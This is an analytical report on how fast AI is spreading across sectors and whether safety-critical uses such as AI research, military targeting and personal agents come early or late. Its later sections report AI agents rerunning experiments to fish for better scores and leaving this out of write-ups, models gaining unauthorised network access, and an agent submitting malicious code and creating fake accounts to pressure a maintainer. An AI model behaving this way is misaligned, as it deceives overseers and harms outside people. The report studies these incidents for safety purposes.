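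Unlike a motor, AI may also be able to help with its own installation. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, explain a new procedure to staff and draft the tests that a regulator requires. If this works well, the work that was slowest when adopting earlier technologies could take much less time. Delays outside the AI system, such as clinical trials and official approval, would remain.

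The historical record is also a biased sample. Economists study electricity, steam and railways because these technologies succeeded. Passenger airships and supersonic airliners also seemed promising, but they never became common and are missing from the averages. A lag of 45 years therefore applies only to technologies that countries did adopt, and doesn't measure how likely a new one is to spread at all. Comin and Hobijn also discarded 394 estimates as implausible, some from African countries that had been through civil wars or decolonisation. Their results may describe orderly adoption better than adoption in a crisis.

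Given these differences, there is little reason to expect AI to take the same 40 or 80 years. The cause of the delay is more likely to apply to AI than its length. In both factories and offices, the main gains came after people had rebuilt their work around the new technology, and this took longest where the old arrangement still worked. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that industries adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, even though the latter seems more revolutionary. A more powerful technology can therefore still spread unevenly.

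The same explanation implies that AI companies could be among the fastest adopters. They are growing quickly, like the industries that built the early electric factories, and they have few old methods to protect. Armed forces are large, old organisations, but nuclear weapons and military aviation show that they don't always wait for a technology to succeed in civilian use. The history of diffusion is good evidence that AI will take time to change most of the economy, but much weaker evidence that it will take as long to reach the uses where a failure would matter most.

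## How unevenly AI has spread across sectors so far

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about a quarter of American businesses use AI in some part of their work. That is fast by historical standards. Electric motors supplied less than 1% of factory power six years after manufacturers first tried them. But estimates of AI use in American workplaces in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted as use.

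### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

The US Census Bureau collects the most frequent figures on businesses' use of AI. Every two weeks it surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements. It then widened the question to cover any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared the surveys before and after the change and found that the rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November.

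In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The share of workers is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if 99 shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 500 employees does, only 1% of the firms use AI, but about half of the employees work at a firm that does.

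*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figure of 18% with two surveys from November 2025. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for work. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, firms that used some form of AI employed 78% of workers, and firms that used language models employed 54%. Allen thinks the gap between 18% and 78% exists mainly because most firms are small, while most people work for large ones.

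That explains less than a quarter of the gap, because weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%. Allen's other explanations must matter more. Businesses that remember the old Census question may still answer yes only for substantial use, and executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacts reply, and those may not be typical.

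The Census figures are more useful for following change. The rate of AI use among all businesses rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. In the winter, businesses expected the rate to reach about 22% within six months, and by late June it was 21.7%. In October, an executive order led the Bureau to change the survey's wording again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". This made little visible difference to the rate, which was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, which covered the two weeks to 1 November.

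Other official figures are older by the time they appear. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses. The department published it in late October, six months after the last interview, and the American rate rose by about five percentage points in that time. The report profiles adopters including a hotel, a coach company and an outdoor play charity, so AI has reached some businesses with no obvious connection to software.

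### The order of sectors

Businesses that work mainly with information use AI most. The table below combines Census figures from winter and spring 2026, taken from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). The last column ranks the same sectors by the share of businesses that paid for an AI product as of September 2026. This ranking comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses corporate spending data from the company Ramp. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI.

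| Sector | Businesses using AI (Census) | Rank by payment (Ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | 39.7% | 1 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 2 |
| Health care and social assistance | about 20% | 5 |
| Retail | about 14% | 4 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | 3 |
| Construction | under 10% | 6 |
| Accommodation and food services | under 10% | 7 |

The two measures agree about the top and bottom of the table, but they rank health care, retail and manufacturing in opposite orders. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and its index misses free chatbots and AI features inside other software, which a clinic might use every day. The middle of any such ranking is therefore unreliable.

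The gaps also shrink when researchers survey workers instead of firms. Allen reports that 63% of finance workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, and the growth figures in the same note imply roughly 40% in manufacturing. The finance rate is about 1.6 times the manufacturing rate on this measure, compared with nearly three times on the Census measure. Large manufacturers employ many of these workers, and some people use chatbots at firms that have not formally adopted AI.

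The type of task may affect AI adoption as much as the sector does. Bonney and colleagues report that among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT, while production, distribution and sourcing are the least common uses. Few firms use it for legal and compliance work, perhaps because mistakes there create liability, as Garcia Luna suggests. A hospital's marketing team may therefore adopt AI before a software company's lawyers do. Most adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, so a firm can count as a user even if most of its departments don't use it.

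### Is health care ahead or behind?

Health care is a good test of the idea that AI reaches safety-critical sectors late. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. The company sells AI services to health care firms, but its figures come from the Census Bureau, and its national rate for the spring matches the 19.8% the Bureau published.

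Health care's lead of three percentage points over the average business in one survey means little, because the standard error for a single sector is about one to three points. In the two surveys after the October rewording, the lead was only 0.4 and 0.3 points. But health care was ahead in all 26 surveys from November 2025 to November 2026, so it is at least keeping up with the average business, though it is still well behind finance.

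The health care and social assistance category includes child care but not drug companies, which the government classifies as manufacturers. Within the category, nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

Much of the use is probably clerical. Bonney and colleagues found that, across all sectors, workers most often used generative AI for writing and editing (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). If health care is similar, many of the clinics that answered yes were drafting letters or summarising notes. The Census question doesn't distinguish these clinics from ones where AI recommends treatments.

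The figures therefore contradict the claim that AI reaches safety-critical sectors late, but they are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim that it reaches safety-critical decisions late. Still, strict regulation has not kept AI out of health care, and a doctor who already uses a chatbot for letters can easily ask it about a dose.

### Personal computers, by users and by hours

By number of users, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the share of working-age adults who used each technology at the same point after its first mass-market product. Figures for use at work show the same pattern. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 24.6% of employed American adults used a computer of any kind at work. Three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 41% of workers used generative AI for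 work. If computer use at work rose steadily from 1984 to 1997, when a survey put it at 49.8%, it did not reach 41% until the early 1990s.

In March 2026, 55% of American workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But of those users, only 24% (about 13% of all workers) had used it every day in the previous week, and 30% had not used it at all that week.

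The comparison probably changes if we count hours of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

If the 41% of American workers who used generative AI also averaged 1.5 hours a week, that comes to about 0.6 hours per worker across the whole workforce (0.41 × 1.5). The 24.6% who used computers in 1984 would have matched this by averaging just 2.5 hours a week each (0.246 × 2.5). A typist or bookkeeper with a computer must often have used it for longer than that in a day, so computers probably took up more working time than generative AI at the same age, although fewer people used them. The estimate is rough, because executives may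 use AI less than their staff do. Hours of human use also become a poor measure once AI agents can work for long periods without supervision.

### Software, the most advanced case

Software developers use AI far more than most other workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers used it daily in 2026. Many will no longer work without it. In early 2025 the research organisation METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%. It began a new trial that August, but the results became unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. METR (2026) explained that these refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is.

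A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that the company accepts into its shared code). The company paid for AI tools and set no limit on their use. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To allow for other causes, it also compared them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

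A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Developers gained most in code repositories created since 2022 and very little in older ones, just as factories built around line shafts gained little from new motors. He and colleagues consider the company unusually well suited to AI, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

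Because of the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the code than human reviewers did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no immediate sign of lower quality. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect human checking to be the limit that keeps software development under control, and at this company it weakened in less than a year.

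Writing more code also doesn't mean releasing much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, measured the effects of successive generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise.

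Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. The earlier formula for an economy with software and construction has an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the same equal weights, it becomes

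Y = (0.5/X1³ + 0.5/X2³)^(−1/3)

Let X1 be coding and X2 the human work around it, such as choosing what to build and testing the result. If coding rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. If the two inputs have equal weights, as assumed here, software has already gained nearly all it can from faster coding alone. Any large further gain would require speeding up or automating the human work.

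### Effects in the rest of the economy

Most businesses outside software report that AI has had little effect on employment. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected a business's total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In every sector except information, at least 92% reported no change.

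Nine in ten executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

These surveys may miss some early effects. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A business that leaves a post unfilled may well tell the Census Bureau that nothing has changed. Interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs. The effects may look small partly because most firms have barely started to reorganise.

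### What AI can do in different occupations

People use Claude most for computing tasks, which made up 35% of conversations on its main consumer service in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), although computing and mathematical jobs account for only about 4% of American employment. But Claude is also used well beyond computing, and in 49% of occupations people had used it for at least a quarter of the tasks. Heavy use by programmers may reflect their enthusiasm as much as Claude's ability.

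In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and what share it would be able to do in a year. In the roughly 9,700 responses it analysed, current estimates varied by occupation and were higher in jobs where people already used Claude for more of the tasks. The expected increase hardly varied by occupation, and was roughly the same for software engineers and construction managers, for example.

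This would make AI different from hybrid corn, which breeders had to adapt to each locality. If general models improve at many kinds of work together, a new model could raise capability in every sector on the same day. But the survey measured users' expectations rather than AI's performance, and it included few people in physical jobs, where progress might be slower.

### One wave or several?

So far, AI has clearly affected work in some sectors sooner than in others, with software well ahead. There is much less evidence that AI became capable of the work at different times in different sectors. Adoption falls somewhere in between, and the sectors with low adoption rates are fewer years behind than those rates suggest.

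The rise in the national rate from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than a year fits a logistic curve with a speed, k, of about 0.5. On that curve, a sector takes about 2.8 years to get from retail's 14% to the information sector's 39.7%:

(ln(0.397/0.603) − ln(0.14/0.86)) / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 years

A sector at 9% adoption would be less than four years behind the information sector. A full rise in adoption takes 8.8 years at this speed, so the sectors' rises would overlap heavily and people would experience them as a single wave.

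The calculation fits a curve to only one year of data and assumes that every sector follows the same path. Adoption may level off early in some sectors, as it did for hybrid corn in some areas. Businesses that don't plan to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their work. If that remains true, many building firms will never follow software companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use inside firms, raises the possibility that gaps could also widen because early adopters are better at fitting AI into their work. But in November 2025 manufacturers, wholesalers and education businesses expected larger increases over the next six months than finance and professional services did, which suggests that some of the slower sectors are catching up.

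Averages for whole sectors also hide the most intensive users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A few AI companies hardly affect an average across more than a million businesses, and the Census survey of businesses excludes the armed forces.

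## Whether the most safety-critical uses come early or late

Five uses stand out as those in which a misaligned system could do the most damage: AI research inside AI companies, military targeting, critical infrastructure such as power grids, government decisions, and personal agents that spend money and send messages. Sector-wide surveys reveal little about these uses. The last column of the table compares each with ordinary commercial use of similar AI.

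| Use | Progress by December 2026 | What people still decide | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and runs experiments | Which problems to work on, which results to trust | Alongside commercial use, and earlier for each new model |
| Military targeting | Large-scale use in a war | Officially, whether to strike | About two years later for language models |
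| Critical infrastructure | Mostly advice, some automatic control | Most operating decisions | Later |
| Government decisions | Wide use by staff, little known delegation | Nearly all formal decisions | Together for drafting, later for decisions |
| Personal agents | Millions of accounts | Which accounts to connect | A commercial product from the start |

### AI research inside AI companies

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. If it was 3% then, a logistic curve through the two figures has a speed, k, of about 3.9 per year:

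k = (ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.03/0.97)) / 1.25 ≈ 3.9

At that speed, a rise from 10% to 90% takes about 14 months, compared with 8.8 years at the speed of recent AI adoption by American businesses. The comparison is loose because one figure is for code and the other is for firms, but the difference is very large.

It is harder to tell how much faster the work goes. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026) had reservations about another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its sample size, wording and the difficulty people have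 in judging such things. The same problems could affect the March poll.

OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this.

People at Anthropic still choose the problems, judge which results to trust and decide when to abandon an approach. But an automated reviewer now does part of the checking by reading proposed code changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude produces.

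Claude does best when it has a score to improve. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also had agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

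In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share is much smaller than the 80% for code, and "leads" is the company's own category.

### Outside tests of automated research

Agents have done much worse when outsiders asked them to supply the ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong older method to beat. Neither had internet access or had seen the paper on the human method.

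Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not fully match it.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. This behavior may matter more for safety than the low scores, because deciding which results to trust is one of the main jobs still left to people.

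Kirgis and his colleagues used a different test, called a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with a limit of six days and a $3,000 budget for the model. The papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

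The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

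The two tests cover only three research questions, and both companies have since released stronger models. The graders in the second test knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead that test, also have a public position to defend, although researchers from the UK AI Security Institute took part too. Evidence on the newest models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

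### How much faster is AI research going?

An AI that can't do research alone can still speed it up. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

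The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the estimate. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers.

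A doubled pace is consistent with the failures in the outside tests, because AI could double the pace by doing half the work instantly while people still did all the thinking about what to try.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts after reading METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could hire the best in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

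Their main evidence is METR's report, from which they infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Treating the 80% as a multiplicative share of the growth gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. If the true overall figure is 1.4 rather than 2, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. The discrepancy could mean that either the forecast or the measurement is badly wrong.

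Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These checks are only partly independent, because some rely on Anthropic's own data or its employees' estimates. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The percentages cover many kinds of progress and the five-month lead covers only one, so they don't strictly conflict.

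Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

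AI is probably already in alignment-critical use, even though fully automated AI research has not arrived. For example, engineers asked Claude to find a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and it found the fault in about two hours. A misaligned system with that kind of access could interfere with its successors long before it could design one.

### Military targeting

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

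Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the strike on the school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic has not denied that Claude was involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…*, June 2026).

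Minab shows that an army has used AI where a misaligned system could do irreversible harm on a large scale. The case is not evidence of misalignment, even if the officials' account is right. A system that recommends a target from old data has malfunctioned, or its operators have misused it, and neither requires the system to have an aim of its own.

It is also hard to know how much of a safeguard the human decision is. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target, which may be enough to notice that a building is a school. A single team would have had time for little more than approving a list. Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. The number of reviewers and the time they had would settle the question, but neither is public.

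Military use of AI followed soon after commercial use. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video, when consumer photo apps could already recognise faces and objects. In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after a summit in November 2026 that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The agreement appeared in no written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (November 2026).

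### Infrastructure and government

Operators of critical infrastructure have been far more cautious. Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues studied four sectors for the research institute RAND in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (2025). They found that most AI in health care, finance and energy was at the lower levels of their capability scale. Energy companies were only starting to explore systems that could run on their own for long periods, while transport had made some progress towards them. The study appeared in September 2025, so it does not cover the year of rapid improvement in AI agents since then.

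Google's data centres are a good example of trusting AI in stages. In 2016 the company began using AI to recommend settings for the cooling equipment, and engineers decided whether to apply them. In 2018 it let the AI control the cooling directly, within fixed safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google had two years to see how well the AI performed on a narrow task before giving it control, and would have paid for most of the damage if the AI had failed.

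Infrastructure can depend on AI even if no operator has put AI in control. A power company could keep AI out of its control room and still run software that AI had written, checked or attacked. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of its security project, Project Glasswing, the AI model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in software used by some of the world's most important systems. Defenders struggled to patch the flaws as fast as AI could find them.

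Government is the hardest of the five to judge. Many officials use AI every week, but a minister who follows a chatbot's advice still signs the decision, and nobody has to record where the idea came from. Governments rarely delegate decisions to AI formally. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. His announcement shows what he intended, but not how much the system has decided since.

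Governments have automated harmful decisions before, with much simpler technology. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. Many of them owed nothing, but they had little power to stop the scheme.

### Personal agents

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse…* (December 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without a new request each time. Their main rival is Meta's Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had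 set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. The number who let Muse spend money may be much smaller.

One agent making a bad purchase is not alignment-critical, because the user can usually return the goods. Millions of agents that share a model pose a larger risk. An update that makes them more likely to deceive would change all of them on the same day. A message with hidden instructions could also spread from agent to agent through email, much as early computer worms did.

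These agents could handle money without first showing years of reliable performance in minor uses. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and extended it to the $20 plan about three months later. Starting with fewer users limits the damage from early faults, but three months is a short time to find rare ones.

### Why the order comes out this way

Regulation explains part of the order. A company needs official clearance to sell software that diagnoses patients, but it generally doesn't need clearance to let an AI edit the code that trains its next model. Most personal agents also reach the public without prior approval. Finance shows that other factors matter too. Buenaventura and colleagues found the most advanced financial uses in trading and investment, risk management and customer service, and banks compete hard in all of these areas.

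AI companies and armies face competition that most power companies don't. An AI company that refuses to use its own model for research may fall behind within months, and a general may fear that the enemy will choose targets faster. A grid operator often has a regional monopoly, so it gains little by being the first to automate its control room, and a blackout would do it serious harm.

Skill helps AI companies in particular, as the AI Futures Project argued, but early adoption does not require it. People can give a personal agent access to their email in a few minutes without knowing how the agent works.

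Secrecy slows objections. Patients can sue a hospital and journalists can investigate it, but METR's readers cannot see most of the evidence about Anthropic, and the public still lacks the Pentagon's findings on Minab. Secrecy removes some of the outside pressure that would make an eager adopter wait, though it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to adopt AI.

The most important difference may be who bears the harm. Google would have paid for overheated computers, and a hospital pays for at least some of its mistakes. But if an army targets the wrong building, the people inside die, and if an AI company trains a misaligned successor, the company gains from being early while everyone shares the danger. Adopters have been most careful when they expected to bear the harm themselves. Robodebt also fits this pattern.

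### Do consequential uses come last?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that consequential uses of AI come last. In regulated civilian sectors, this is mostly right if it refers to decisions and not to whole sectors. Clinics adopted AI about as early as the average business, but there is little sign that many have let it choose treatments unsupervised. Power companies have also moved slowly. The claim's main weakness is that doctors and officials can rely on a chatbot's advice without telling anyone, so formal rules may make adoption look later than it is.

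The claim fails for AI research and military targeting. Narayanan and Kapoor never applied it to the military. They could also reply that Anthropic did extend trust in stages, from snippets of code to whole files to hours of delegated work. But the later stages took little more than a year, inside one company, and outsiders saw only part of what went wrong. Personal agents are a third exception, because people put them to consequential use as soon as they launched commercially.

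People had a few years of experience with chatbots before these uses arrived, whereas the atomic bomb came before nuclear power. Some of that experience was relevant. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT and cited court cases that did not exist. If the officials' account of Minab is right, over-reliance on AI contributed to that disaster too. A response to the lawyers' mistake that took four years would have been complete in 2027, a year after the 2026 war in Iran.

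## Whether safe behaviour in minor uses predicts safe behaviour in major ones

The lawyers' misplaced trust in ChatGPT was a useful warning because people in other jobs were likely to make the same mistake. The staged adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect relies instead on evidence of good behaviour, and it protects people only if a system that behaves well in minor work will also behave well in major work.

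### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an AI system completes n independent tasks without a failure. If it fails each time with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean uses, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

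If an AI system completes 10,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. That may be good enough for drafting letters, although a service with a million uses a day could still fail 300 times a day. Major uses may be too rare to build up a record of their own. If a power grid has ten emergencies a year, an AI system would need to handle every emergency for 300 years without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of them.

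The letters can't be used as evidence about the emergencies, because the formula assumes that every task has the same p, and 10,000 letters measure only the failure rate for letters. Suppose one system is safe everywhere, while another is just as safe with letters but fails half the time when it controls something important. Both are equally likely to produce 10,000 clean letters, so someone who gave the second kind of system a 10% chance beforehand should still give it 10% afterwards, even after ten million letters.

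Minor and major tasks are usually related to some degree. A careless or incompetent system will usually make mistakes in minor work too, so a clean record there is good evidence against faults that minor work would reveal, but no evidence against faults that appear only with higher stakes, wider powers or different incentives.

How safely a model behaves can depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from the company's own testing and training. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 120 million. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error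 had connected it to the internet. Nobody could have predicted the risk in those tests from an average over the hundreds of millions of other transcripts.

### Unfamiliar conditions

An AI system can learn the wrong lesson and still perform well until conditions change. One model that seemed to detect pneumonia had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. A game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right end of the level in training. Wars and grid emergencies are rare, so major uses are especially likely to put a system in conditions it has seldom met.

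In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two models behaved far worse than it had expected in one such setting. AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

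The task had no apparent solution because of a mistake in its setup, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Expert testers had expected the models' good behaviour to carry over to a new setting, but it did not.

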